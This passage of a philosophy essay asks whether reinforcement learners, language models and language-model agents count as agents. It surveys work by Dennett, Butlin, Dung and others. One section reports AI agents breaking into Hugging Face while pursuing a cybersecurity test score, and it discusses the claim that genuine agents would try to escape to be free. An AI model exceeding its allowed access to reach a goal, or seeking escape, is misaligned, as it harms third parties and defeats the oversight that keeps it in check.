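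Jaeger doesn't think larger models would change this, because agency depends on how a system is organised. A cell needs enzymes to read its genes, but it makes those enzymes by reading its genes. The enzymes also fold into their working shapes only under conditions that the whole cell maintains. Engineers keep a computer's programs separate from its hardware so that one machine can run many programs. Jaeger accepts that a program can simulate a system that produces itself, as programs have done for decades. But somebody else supplied the instructions and the computer that the simulation runs on.

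Jaeger also argued that algorithms can't use common sense or cope with ill-defined problems. Progress in language models since 2023 has made that claim much harder to defend. But the argument about existence doesn't depend on it, because a very capable system might still lose nothing when it fails.

Having something at stake is harder to define. Suppose engineers build a robot that permanently loses its memory if its battery runs flat, and that spends its days looking for sockets. The robot's activity preserves memory that would otherwise disappear. Jaeger could object that the engineers chose both the danger and the response, but that objection is again about origin. Jaeger could also object that the robot didn't build its own parts, but someone with a pacemaker didn't build the device and still has a great deal to lose if it stops.

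The robot maintains itself a little and a bacterium does so far more, which suggests that having something at stake is a matter of degree. Many people will feel that the robot wouldn't mind losing its memory, but a bacterium probably has no feelings about dying either. Jaeger's argument describes a large difference between bacteria and most present machines. It doesn't show that a system with nothing at stake can't act, unless we already accept that action requires stakes.

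### The vending machine that moved to Panama

Dennett argued that people's purposes are just as derived as a machine's. His example of a machine with derived purposes is a vending machine that accepts US quarters. It goes into a certain state whenever someone inserts an object with the right weight, thickness, diameter and metal. If that object is a worthless disc, the machine has made a mistake, but only because its makers and owners want it to detect quarters.

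American mints once made Panama's quarter-balboa coins from the same stock as US quarters, so a standard vending machine can't distinguish them. Suppose a drinks company in Panama chooses the machine because it accepts quarter-balboas. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but accepting a quarter-balboa used to be a mistake and is now a success, while accepting a US quarter is now a mistake.

Critics of machine agency can agree with all of this. Dennett's claim that the same holds for organisms, with natural selection in place of the drinks company, is more controversial. A frog will snap at a lead pellet tossed to it. The signal from the frog's eye is wrong if it means "fly" but right if it means "small dark moving thing". Dennett thinks that only the function for which the signal evolved could settle which it means, and that if this function has two equally good descriptions, there is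 no further fact about the signal's meaning.

Dennett supports this with a story about a robot. You want to see the twenty-fifth century, so you build a giant robot to protect you until 2401 and hibernate in a capsule inside it. You can't guide the robot while you are unconscious, so it has to find energy, avoid danger and make its own plans for four centuries. It may start projects that last a hundred years, and another robot might even persuade it to abandon you. He argues that if the robot's goals are merely derived because you built it to keep you alive, then ours are merely derived too, because natural selection built us to preserve our genes.

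The comparison has a weakness, part of which Dennett admits. You wanted to survive before you built the robot, but genes don't want anything, and natural selection has no foresight. We can borrow a goal only from someone who has it, so it seems wrong to say people borrow their goals from their genes. Nicholson can therefore still say that a machine serves its maker's interests and that an organism has no maker. But Dennett's argument does weaken step 2 if "arises from the system itself" means that the goal must have started there. A person's taste for sweet food, for example, started with their ancestors but is still their own.

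We can also learn little about stakes from the vending machine. A baker wants yeast for its gas, and a brewer wants it for its alcohol, so what counts as good yeast changes between the bakery and the brewery, just as what counts as a good coin changed in Panama. But too much heat kills the yeast in both places, so the yeast also has a standard of its own, whoever is using it. Rust would ruin the vending machine in both countries too, but the machine does nothing to avoid rust.

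Dretske, who made learning the mark of an agent, took a position in between. He thought that an artefact couldn't leave the factory with states that had a meaning of their own, but could acquire them by learning from its surroundings. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that this requires a sharp line between a period of learning, in which a state acquires its meaning, and a later period in which the state can be mistaken. Any such line seems arbitrary. This is a serious objection to Dretske's theory of meaning, but his position at least shows that being an artefact doesn't obviously mean having only borrowed goals.

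### Guidance from outside

Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, question the contrast between organisms and machines in another way. They argue that goal-directed behaviour in general depends on guidance from what they call a field, which is larger than the thing it guides. For example, a dung beetle takes its ball of dung away from the pile in a straight line, before other beetles can steal it. If the beetle meets a stone or a bush, it gets back on course by using the pattern of polarised light in the sky. When researchers blocked beetles' view of the sky with small shields, the beetles could no longer find their way. A map or a fixed series of steps in the beetle's brain would be much less reliable, because a single stumble could send the beetle in the wrong direction.

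Cells in a growing embryo also depend on outside guidance. Each cell follows chemical gradients much larger than itself and has no information of its own about where in the embryo it should go. On this account, even a rock falling down a well is very slightly goal-directed, because gravity directs it towards the bottom.

Babcock and McShea define agency as a system's control over its own parts, and they hold that it comes in degrees. They compare a swimmer whom a current carries out to sea with one who swims out to escape some noisy children. Both move away from the shore, but the second swimmer's own wants direct the muscles. This definition doesn't require life. Babcock and McShea don't conclude that rocks are agents, but they attribute a small degree of agency to a hurricane, whose rotation directs the formation of its eye.

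Their account also implies that a bacterium has more agency when there is no food gradient to follow, because nothing outside it then directs its movement. Such a bacterium wanders and eventually starves. Babcock and McShea accept this implication and say that organisms do best when they give up some of their agency to their surroundings. But following a guide doesn't seem to make someone less of an agent, since a hiker who reads a map is acting at least as much as one who is lost.

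The account is more convincing about directions than about goals. The beetle uses the light in the sky to keep a straight course, but the light doesn't explain why the beetle is leaving the pile. We need to know about the beetle, including its evolution, to explain that. So the example doesn't show that the goal of getting away comes from outside the beetle.

Their discussion of control is more useful against the argument from borrowed goals. They use Dennett's example of someone throwing dice. The throw determines how the dice land, but the thrower doesn't control them, because A controls B only if changes in A reliably produce changes in B. Someone who builds a self-steering boat and sends it across a lake likewise determines its destination. If the builder then changes their mind, the boat will carry on as before, whereas a radio-controlled boat would turn round. The builder's control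 is a reason to treat the radio-controlled boat as part of somebody else's action, but the builder has no such control over the self-steering boat once it has left the shore. The self-steering boat may still not be an agent, but we can't rule it out just because somebody chose where it should go.

### Goals from upbringing

People acquire many of their goals from others, but a goal's origin doesn't determine whose goal it is now. Someone whose parents taught them to keep promises may still keep them thirty years later, when the parents are dead, and few would say that the goal belongs to the parents.

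A critic can answer that the adult has had the chance to reject the goal. Many people do give up what their parents taught them, and those who keep it have in some sense made it their own. This seems to be part of how brainwashing differs from an ordinary upbringing, since victims of brainwashing can't easily reconsider what others have instilled in them. But this answer makes the test whether an agent can revise its goals rather than where they came from, and it isn't obvious that machines must fail that test. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026) describes recent AI agents as able to represent, evaluate and revise their own goals.

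The critic might then ask what standard a machine uses to revise its goals. If its designers supplied the standard, the machine is still relying on something borrowed. But a person who gives up a goal also relies on some other value, such as fairness, which came from somewhere too. If an agent had to choose every standard it used, it would need a further standard for each choice, and nobody could start. Revision can make a goal more fully someone's own, even though it can't remove every outside influence.

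If bacteria are agents, agency in general also can't require the ability to revise goals. A bacterium can change how it pursues food but can't decide that food doesn't matter. Requiring this ability would therefore favour some machines over bacteria, which is the opposite of what critics of machine agency want. The requirement better suits Bratman's fuller kind of agency, in which people have policies about their own desires.

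### Norms that come from habits

If having something at stake required a metabolism, ordinary robots would almost certainly have nothing at stake. *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint* describes how some researchers have looked for another source of norms in habits, which can sustain themselves, as smoking does. Two ways of tying shoelaces may work equally well, but someone who has always used one will find the other awkward. The habit sets a standard for tying laces, and that standard is unrelated to staying alive.

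Egbert and Barandiaran built a computer model of how habits form and persist in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior* (2014). They compare a habit to a path across grass. The more people walk along it, the less grass grows there, and the more likely the next person is to take it. Their simulated robot leaves a trail of records as it moves. Each record stores the state of the robot's sensors and motors at one moment and how that state was changing. When the robot is later in a similar state, these records push its motors to change as they did before and pull it back towards familiar states.

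Each record has a weight w, which determines how strongly it affects the motors. It starts at zero, where the record has a moderate influence, and then changes at this rate:

dw/dt = −1 + 20 / (1 + e<sup>1000r²</sup>)

Here r is the distance between the robot's present state and the recorded one, with each sensor and motor scaled from 0 to 1. The −1 makes every record fade, and the other term strengthens records close to the robot's present state.

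| Distance r from the recorded state | Change in weight per unit of time |
|---|---|
| 0 | +9 |
| 0.05 | about +0.5 |
| 0.1 | about −1 |

A record therefore grows stronger only while the robot is back in very nearly the same state. If the robot stays away for 1,000 units of time, the factor by which the weight scales the record's influence falls to about 15% of its starting value. A pattern of behaviour can last only if it keeps bringing the robot back to the records that produce it.

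In the first experiment, the robot moved along a line with a light on it. For 20 units of time, a separate program drove it back and forth on one side of the light. When the records then controlled the robot, it kept moving in nearly the same way, and it returned to this pattern after Egbert and Barandiaran moved it. In the second experiment, they trained a two-wheeled robot to approach a light directly, approach it with a wiggle, or avoid it. The trained behaviour lasted longer than the original records could have stayed effective without reinforcement.

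The third experiment matters most for the question of borrowed goals because the robot was not trained. Egbert and Barandiaran gave it 5,000 records from random walks and repeatedly placed it somewhere new. It settled into a few repeated patterns, which they sorted by eye into five kinds. In one, it went round the light in a square with rounded corners. Nobody chose this path, but the robot's designers wrote the rule that repetition strengthens a pattern. *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box* later found that a robot's senses limit which habits can form, so robots with the same kind of sense develop similar habits.

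The model is good evidence that a machine can develop lasting patterns of behaviour that no designer chose. *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network* presents a later controller of this type and states the motive for the work. It argues that copying intelligent behaviour under norms imposed from outside isn't enough, and that researchers should also ask why a system generates its own norms.

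It is less clear that the model gives the robot anything to lose. If something prevents the robot from performing a habit, the records fade and the habit disappears, but the robot remains intact and can form another. A habit may even harm the robot that has it. The path across the grass also lasts only while people use it, and nobody considers it an agent. To make a stronger case for agency, researchers would have to show that a habit responds to threats in ways that help it survive, for instance by changing the robot's route when something blocks part of it. Egbert and Barandiaran had not yet studied this in detail. They also left open whether one habit could be enough for agency or whether it takes a network of habits that regulate one another. A network would be the better candidate, because it could have an interest in giving up one of its habits to preserve the rest.

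### Agents that are not alive as a whole

In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk (2024) argues that an agent doesn't have to be alive. The three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues don't mention life, and Tomczyk applies them to two kinds of system that aren't alive as a whole: an organised group, and a person together with a device such as a smartphone, when each continually affects what the other does next.

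A group can have norms that none of its members brought to it. In a queue, for instance, each person waits because the others expect it, and the arrangement influences their behaviour in a way that no single member can. Tomczyk doubts that a queue has a goal, but thinks groups formed for a purpose can set their own norms and maintain them through communication.

John Mingers objects that a group doesn't produce its members, who can leave when they like and belong to several groups at once. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann had suggested that the parts of a social system are acts of communication, which do produce further acts of communication. Mingers replies that Luhmann doesn't explain how these arise from the people involved. This seems a fair complaint, since a committee can't communicate without its members.

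Tomczyk concedes that in both kinds of system the living parts supply the norms. The person with the smartphone has the intentions, and without that person the combined system would have no values to pursue, at least with present technology. If her argument is right, a driver and a navigation app may together form one agent whose own goal is to reach the destination. That wouldn't make the app an agent, any more than a driver's hand is one. Tomczyk treats wholly artificial systems as a separate question but doesn't rule out that engineers will one day build an autonomous agent that isn't biologically alive. Her examples count against the claim that every agent must itself be a living thing, but Jaeger could accept them and still hold that only living things can give an agent its goals.

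## Which AI systems count as agents?

AI systems such as navigation apps, game-playing programs and chatbots differ greatly in what they can change and what they predict. Some game-playing programs use reinforcement learning. They try actions, receive a number called a reward after each one, and gradually change how they act to collect more total reward. Some of these programs have no model of their surroundings and learn only how good each action tends to be. Others learn what each action leads to and search through possible futures before they act.

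Chatbots run on language models. A language model by itself only adds to a text, one word or part of a word at a time. A language-model agent also has tools and memory.

| System | What it can change | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner without a model | The state of its game or surroundings, which affects what it meets next | How much reward will follow each action, but not what will happen |
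| Reinforcement learner that searches ahead | The same | What each action will lead to, and how much reward a series of actions will bring |
| Bare language model | The text it is adding to, and perhaps what a reader thinks or does | The next word |
| Language-model agent | Files, programs, websites or machines, and its own stored notes | The next word and often, in the text it writes, what each step of a task will do |

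### Learning what an action is worth

Engineers routinely call reinforcement learners "agents", and Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that they are right to. One of Butlin's examples is DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games about as well as people do. It receives the pixels on the screen and the change in the score, and responds with moves of the joystick. It has no model of the game. Instead, it estimates how much reward will follow each action in each situation, and after every action it corrects the estimate by some fraction of this error:

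error = R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the estimate for the action a that the program just took in situation s. R is the immediate reward, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action a′ in the new situation s′. γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count less.

In an invented game, a program can take a coin worth 1 point, which ends the game, or a key worth nothing. The key lets it open a door worth 10 points, which also ends the game. Suppose that γ is 0.9, that every estimate starts at zero, and that the program corrects its estimates by half the error. If it happens to take the key and open the door in its first three games, its estimates change as follows:

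| After game | Estimate for taking the key | Estimate for opening the door |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |

By the end of the second game, the estimate for the key is higher than the most points the coin could ever give, although taking the key has never given a point by itself. With more games, the two estimates approach 9 and 10.

The 9 is an internal prediction, since it stands for a later reward and affects what the program does now. But it contains no information about doors. Suppose the program has also learned that the coin is worth 1, and someone then makes the door worthless. If the program always picks the action with the higher estimate, it will take the key in six more games before switching to the coin. A program that had learned what the key leads to could switch after finding the door worthless once. Psychologists run a similar test on animals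 when they spoil a food and see whether the animal still works for it.

The program without a model acts somewhat as people do out of habit. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) compares such programs to fast, automatic human thinking, and points out that people think both fast and slowly and can act intentionally. A driver who brakes from habit still brakes on purpose. The comparison is limited, because the driver could also stop to think about braking, which the program can't do.

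### Butlin's test

Butlin starts from Dretske's view that an agent must have learned to respond as it does, and argues that this requirement is too easy to meet. AlexNet, a program from 2012, learned to sort photographs into a thousand categories. A pattern of activity inside it came to indicate pandas, and training connected the pattern to the label "panda" for that reason. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions, but it doesn't seem to pursue anything.

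What AlexNet lacks, according to Butlin, is any sensitivity to instrumental value, which is the value an action has because of what it makes possible later. The label AlexNet gives to one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next. The program in the game with the key takes the key because doing so led to points later. Butlin holds that an agent must have learned to produce its outputs by a process that is sensitive to such effects and that promotes good results over a whole series of steps. This has some surprising consequences:

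- A program that plans with a model its programmers supplied is not an agent, because it has learned nothing. This seems to exclude a simple navigation app.
- A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best is not usually an agent either, because pulling one lever doesn't change what it meets next.
- A program that engineers have stopped from learning any more is still an agent if its earlier learning explains what it does.
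- A program that engineers train to copy a reinforcement learner move for move is not an agent, even if it copies perfectly.

The verdict on the copy is the hardest of these to accept. The copy could play the game with the key exactly as the original does, and might even work the same way inside. Butlin replies that whether something is an agent depends on its history, and accepts that an exact replica of an adult, formed by chance, would not be an agent at first. But a person's habit of keeping promises can be their own wherever it came from, so it isn't clear why a copied habit of taking the key couldn't be the copy's own. Butlin's test works better as an account of how goals first arise in a machine than as a way to rule out machines that got their goals some other way.

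Even so, the argument gives a good reason to call the original program a minimal agent. It changes its situation, it learned to do so from the results that followed, and a game can go well or badly by a standard it acquired through learning. Butlin sets aside theories designed for organisms, so the argument doesn't show that the program has anything to lose.

### Searching ahead and acting for reasons

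A reinforcement learner that searches ahead comes closer to the person deciding between the bus and a walk. Butlin describes one called R-Max, which learns two tables. One records what tends to follow each action in each situation, and the other records how much reward each situation brings. Before acting, R-Max uses these tables to plan. It calculates the results of every series of actions up to a fixed length and begins the best one.

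In a later paper (2023), Butlin argues that such systems act for reasons. They represent facts that count in favour of an action, given their goals, and act on those facts. If R-Max took the key, it would do so because its table records that the key leads to the door and that the door brings points.

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung objects that this shows only that the system calculates the value of results. The part of a person's brain that controls reaching may also calculate where different movements would put the hand, but the person isn't aware of these calculations, and they aren't the person's reasons. Dung argues that reasons have to belong to the whole system. On this view, they do if the system has beliefs that it can correct on new evidence and combine with different wants, and if it can reflect on its reasons and accept or reject them.

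Dung leaves open whether anything less would be enough. Something less probably should be, because few dogs reflect on their reasons, and Davidson's cook added sage without reasoning about it first. The requirement that beliefs combine freely is more useful here. R-Max can use its information about the key only to collect the reward its designers defined. If it could also use that information to keep somebody else away from the door, the case for saying it believes the key opens the door would be much stronger.

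### Degrees of artificial agency

Dung's own proposal is to stop looking for a single line and describe each system on five dimensions.

| Dimension | What a low level takes | What a high level takes |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking or keeping certain states in many different situations | Choosing actions by the value of their expected results |
| Autonomy | Starting to act without anyone's prompting | Relying mostly on what it has learned |
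| Efficacy | Controlling something, such as a virtual world, under supervision | Acting on the physical world without help |
| Planning | Having learned that some actions pay off only later | Carrying out coherent plans over long periods |
| Intentionality | Acting on beliefs | Reflecting on its reasons and accepting or rejecting them |

One system is more of an agent than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. A bacterium starts its own movements, while a chess program plans far better but runs only when someone begins a game. On this account, neither is more of an agent overall, and comparing them this way describes them better than classifying each as an agent or not.

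Dung's account also has some odd results. It gives less agency to someone who is fully paralysed and can communicate only with their eyes, because they score low on efficacy. It also still needs a line between agents and other things, since a system must have some goal-directedness to be an agent at all. For Dung, this means that attributing goals to the system must help to predict what it does, which is roughly where Dennett drew the line. Dung says that a pocket calculator has no goals because there is no state it continually seeks, yet credits large language models with the goal of predicting text accurately. The difference isn't obvious, since a bare language model does nothing to obtain more text to predict once it has finished its sentence.

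In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) also treat agency as a matter of degree. They build on the idea that an agent would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. They rank a language model below a self-driving car in one respect, because the language model has only learned which responses go with which prompts, while the car has a model of what steering and braking do. Their kind of agency requires freedom to choose the means to a goal, but not the goal itself.

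Before today's agents, Dung wrote that ChatGPT acts only when someone gives it a prompt, and that a person then has to do something with the text. Many language-model agents now run programs and edit files themselves, so they have efficacy that the earlier chatbots lacked. But Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, observes that a request, a schedule or some other outside event still sets off most current agents. This seems a minor shortcoming, because when a noise wakes a guard dog and it chases a burglar, the chase is still the dog's own action.

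### Why predicting the next word is not enough

A bare language model does nothing but predict, yet it may not pass every test based on anticipation, because its predictions during training never affect what it is given next. The model is given a passage that somebody else wrote and predicts the next word. The training program then adjusts the model to make the actual next word more likely, and the passage continues as written, whatever the model predicted. The model is like a chess commentator who may predict every move correctly but has no effect on the game.

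Butlin concludes that a model with only this training is not an agent, because it had no chance to learn to choose words for their later effects. The model still wouldn't be an agent if it compared several possible continuations before choosing a word, as long as it did so only to guess the next word better.

When a language model writes, each word it produces becomes part of the text it reads next. The text so far is then something like the model's own situation, which it changes with every word. To anticipate its future situation, the model would need an internal state that represents later text and affects the word it writes now.

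Researchers at Anthropic found such a state in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to continue a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it wrote any of the second line, activity patterns associated with the words "rabbit" and "habit" were already present inside it. It then wrote a line ending in "rabbit".

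The experimenters then suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", and the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a pattern for "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green". They added target words this way in 25 poems, and the model ended the line with the target word in 70% of cases. This is strong evidence of an internal prediction, because changing the state that stood for the later word changed the earlier words to suit it.

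Later results are more mixed. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, improvised on the same rhyming task. On programming problems, it sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, even when the problems were similar. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models of several sizes. The larger ones could, for example, write "an" rather than "a" because the next word would be "accountant". When writing rhymes, the models often identified a rhyming word in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

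*What's the Plan?* (2026), on the other hand, reported planning in models with as few as a billion parameters, fewer than Gemma-2-2B has. At the end of the first line, the researchers pushed a model towards a rhyme and checked whether the words leading up to the rhyme changed too. The studies conflict partly because they used different tests. Pushing a model towards a rhyme can show that it can carry a target forward and write towards it, but not that it would have picked a target unaided.

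Even the best example of a model planning ahead covers about one line of verse, and it can be explained without agency. Poets choose their words to reach a rhyme, so a model can predict those words better if it works out which rhyme is coming. The plan might therefore be a prediction of a poet's plan, though it still guides the model's writing when the poem is new and there is no other poet. The difference between predicting a planner and being one seems small here. But the model has no reason to prefer one later text to another, apart from how likely each text is.

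Further training can supply something like that, because developers also use reinforcement learning to reward a model's answers as a whole. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of course slides, Butlin revised the earlier verdict in a 2024 paper. Bare models became a borderline case, because they can learn some things from the text they are given. Chatbots trained with reinforcement learning qualified as agents, with reservations, and systems that review their own attempts and use what they find to improve qualified easily.

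### The case against language models as autonomous agents

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) reach a different conclusion by applying the three conditions that Barandiaran helped formulate in 2009. They think agency requires more than drawing suitable inferences from information. They accept that a language model would easily count as an agent if such inferences were enough. A model can work out, for example, that someone should take an umbrella because rain is forecast.

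A language model is not an individual in the researchers' sense because people build and run it, and nothing it writes helps to keep it in existence. It is even hard to say what the system is. It could be the text passing through, the operations on the text, or the computer, which stays the same whether or not the model is running. The model doesn't have its own norms either, because its developers choose the measure of error that shapes it. On whether the model is the source of what happens, the researchers compare its response to a prompt to something rolling downhill.

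Barandiaran and Almendros allow that the last point is only partly true of language-model agents. Engineers give these agents memory, tools, ways to plan and check their own work, and other agents to work with. Barandiaran and Almendros compare such an agent to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and recovers some control of his life with notes and photographs. An agent that writes instructions to itself can change the conditions that steer its later behavior. They still conclude that it isn't an autonomous agent, because it doesn't produce itself or its norms.

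Some of their supporting evidence is now out of date. They said that models don't notice their mistakes unless someone asks, and that errors build up when no person is there to catch them. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will get through 50 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time. But current agents often test their own work and correct what fails, and an agent that fixed half its mistakes would succeed about 60% of the time. Ferreira describes agents that revise their plans, check their progress and carry on until they judge the task complete.

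This progress doesn't affect Barandiaran and Almendros's main argument, because a system could complete every task and still not produce itself. But it does show that a system can change its situation flexibly, over many steps, without being the kind of individual they require. One can conclude either that such a system isn't an agent, or that self-production explains how agency began in nature but doesn't define it.

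### Does one goal hold the system together?

Perrier and Bennett (2025) raise a different doubt in *Position*, arguing that people wrongly treat language-model agents as normal agents that can keep to a coherent goal. These agents inherit the weaknesses of the models inside them, such as making things up and letting users trick them into ignoring their instructions. Memory and tools don't fully fix these weaknesses.

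Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, responds to this sort of worry by making some unity of purpose a condition of agency. Someone at a buffet who wants both to eat a lot and to have their friends' respect has to weigh one against the other in a fairly stable way. A system that pursued whichever goal came up, then undid its own work in pursuit of the next, would achieve little, however well it planned each step. The more elaborate a system's planning, the more it needs something to keep its goals consistent. Shea thinks this condition is mostly missing from accounts that look for goals and plans inside AI systems. Accounts like Dennett's already include it, because we can predict a system's behaviour from its goals only if that behaviour is coherent.

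Researchers can also measure how well a system keeps to a goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* studies a language model that had to find its way to a goal across a grid. The model coped when the researchers altered the grid without making it harder, but objects that resembled the goal misled it. The researchers could also recover a rough map of where the model and the goal were from the model's internal activity. Many of the model's apparent mistakes made sense given errors in this map. Someone watching only the moves might have thought that the model had stopped pursuing the goal, when in fact it was wrong about where the goal was.

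### An assigned goal and the refusal test

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to do well on a cybersecurity test. Many people took this as a sign that AI systems had begun to act for themselves.

An article in Social Europe argues the opposite. It defines agency as the capacity to form one's own goals, and offers a simple test, which is whether a system can refuse a task because of its own values or interests. The OpenAI agents kept pursuing the goal they were given, even though many of the tasks were impossible as instructed. Real agents, the article argues, would have questioned such tasks and tried to escape in order to be free.

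People who carry out absurd or harmful orders are still considered agents. The author argues that this is because they could refuse. To obey, they have to overcome their judgement or at least their discomfort, and these systems have neither.

Some of the agents did refuse, however, and called the others' actions unethical. The author attributes this to chance, because the same models refused in some runs and joined in during others. That suspicion is reasonable, but if joining in shows a lack of agency and refusing shows only random variation, no behaviour could count as evidence of agency. People are inconsistent too, and may follow an order they refused a few days earlier.

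To test whether the refusals were random, researchers could give the same agents many tasks that differed only in how harmful they were. If the agents refused harmless tasks about as often as harmful ones, chance would be a good explanation. If refusals rose steadily with the harm, something in the system would be responding to it. A critic could still say that developers had trained the agents to refuse, but parents also teach children to refuse some things.

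The best reply is that the test, like a requirement that agents be able to revise their goals, demands more than agency requires. Bacteria would fail it, and spiders probably would too. The article gives good reason to think the OpenAI agents weren't rebelling, but it doesn't show that they weren't acting, because a system can choose its own means to a goal somebody else set.

### Verdicts

The table applies the main accounts to the four systems. In it, "language-model agent" means the whole arrangement of model, loop, memory and tools. This follows *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), which uses "agency" for a kind of process and "agent" for a system whose internal architecture is capable of that process. Drawing the system's boundary elsewhere could change some of the answers.

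| Account | Reinforcement learner without a model | Reinforcement learner that searches ahead | Bare language model | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-maintenance | No, it doesn't produce or repair itself | No, planning doesn't maintain it | No, and prompts set off everything it does | No, though its notes and tools make it more the source of what happens |
| Internal prediction that guides behaviour | Yes, it predicts later reward | Yes, it compares predicted results | In part, since some models prepare for a later word | Yes, if the plans it writes guide what it does |
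| Anticipation that the system itself produces and maintains | No, others built and maintain what predicts | No, for the same reason | No, for the same reason | No, though it could be part of a larger system that qualifies |
| Acting on beliefs and desires | Doubtful, since nothing in it stands for the result it brings about | Perhaps, if its tables count as beliefs | Doubtful, since writing about a want isn't wanting | Perhaps, if its stored goals and information work as desires and beliefs do |
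| Best described as pursuing goals | Yes, once it plays well | Yes | Weakly, since "it continues the text" predicts nearly as much | Yes, when it keeps to a task through setbacks |
| Would change if its actions had different effects | Yes, while it can still learn | Yes, if it can update its model | No, unless the text shows it the change | Often, since it can read the result and try something else |
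| Learned to act for later results (Butlin) | Yes | Yes, if it learned its model | No in 2022, borderline in 2024 | Yes, if it learns from its training or its own attempts what works |

Two of the criteria in the table exclude every system, and both require that a system made itself what it is. No improvement in planning would change those results, but a language-model agent that kept to its goals more reliably would have a stronger claim to agency under several of the other criteria.

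### What a verdict leaves open

Calling a system an agent does not settle whether it matters morally for its own sake. Most people think we owe bacteria nothing, even those who call them agents. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Long, Sebo and colleagues argue that a more demanding kind of agency, which they call robust agency, might give a being moral status even without consciousness. Robust agency involves pursuing goals through states that work like beliefs, desires and intentions, perhaps with the ability to reflect on them. They also argue that certain kinds of planning and reasoning, which AI systems may soon have, might be enough for robust agency. They don't claim to know either of these things, but they conclude that the chance is too high for AI companies to ignore.

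Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that some existing systems may have wellbeing. Their main example is a simulated town in which each of the 25 characters runs on a language model and has files that record its beliefs, desires and plans. One character, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited others and organised it with them. If a life goes better when desires come true, and these characters have desires, then their lives can go well or badly.

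According to the slides on the debate, Butlin accepts that the characters are agents but doubts that they have desires. The doubt rests on the example of an imaginary man who turns on every radio he comes across. He sees no point in doing so, and it is unconnected to anything else he cares about. Something in him leads to the behaviour, but it would be odd to say he is better off with the radios on. Human desires affect one another, and people drop some when they conflict or disappoint, but the designers fixed the characters' goals, and nothing that happened in the town could change those goals.

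This is a good objection to the characters in the town, and it fits Shea's point about unity of purpose, but it is weaker as a general objection because engineers could build agents whose goals do affect one another. The harder disagreement is about consciousness. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a being that works just as a person does but experiences nothing, and then give it one unchanging experience, of a plain white field. They think adding this experience couldn't be what makes the being's achievements good for it, and they conclude that consciousness isn't what matters. Someone who thinks consciousness does matter can answer that they chose the wrong experience, because the being may need to feel pleased or disappointed, and a white field doesn't provide that.

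Responsibility is a separate question. A writer in Social Europe worries that if we call AI systems agents, their makers will escape blame. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models can't be responsible in any case, because they don't stand behind what they produce as a person stands behind a promise. A model gives each possible next word a probability, and a program usually picks one partly at random. Keshet is right that this variation isn't choice, but that does little to settle whether the system is responsible, because engineers can turn the randomness off, and responsibility can hardly depend on that setting.

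Dai applies List and Pettit's conditions for responsibility and finds that control is the hardest for AI systems to meet. A model may represent one action as better than another but be unable to take the better one. Language-model agents with tools have more control than the chatbots of 2024, so this obstacle is shrinking. But even if an agent has full control, others can still be to blame for what it does. Ferreira assigns responsibility to whoever authorised the agent to act for them or, if nobody did, to its owner. People already treat animals in much the same way, since a dog's owner has to pay the doctor if the dog bites a visitor, even though the dog did the biting.
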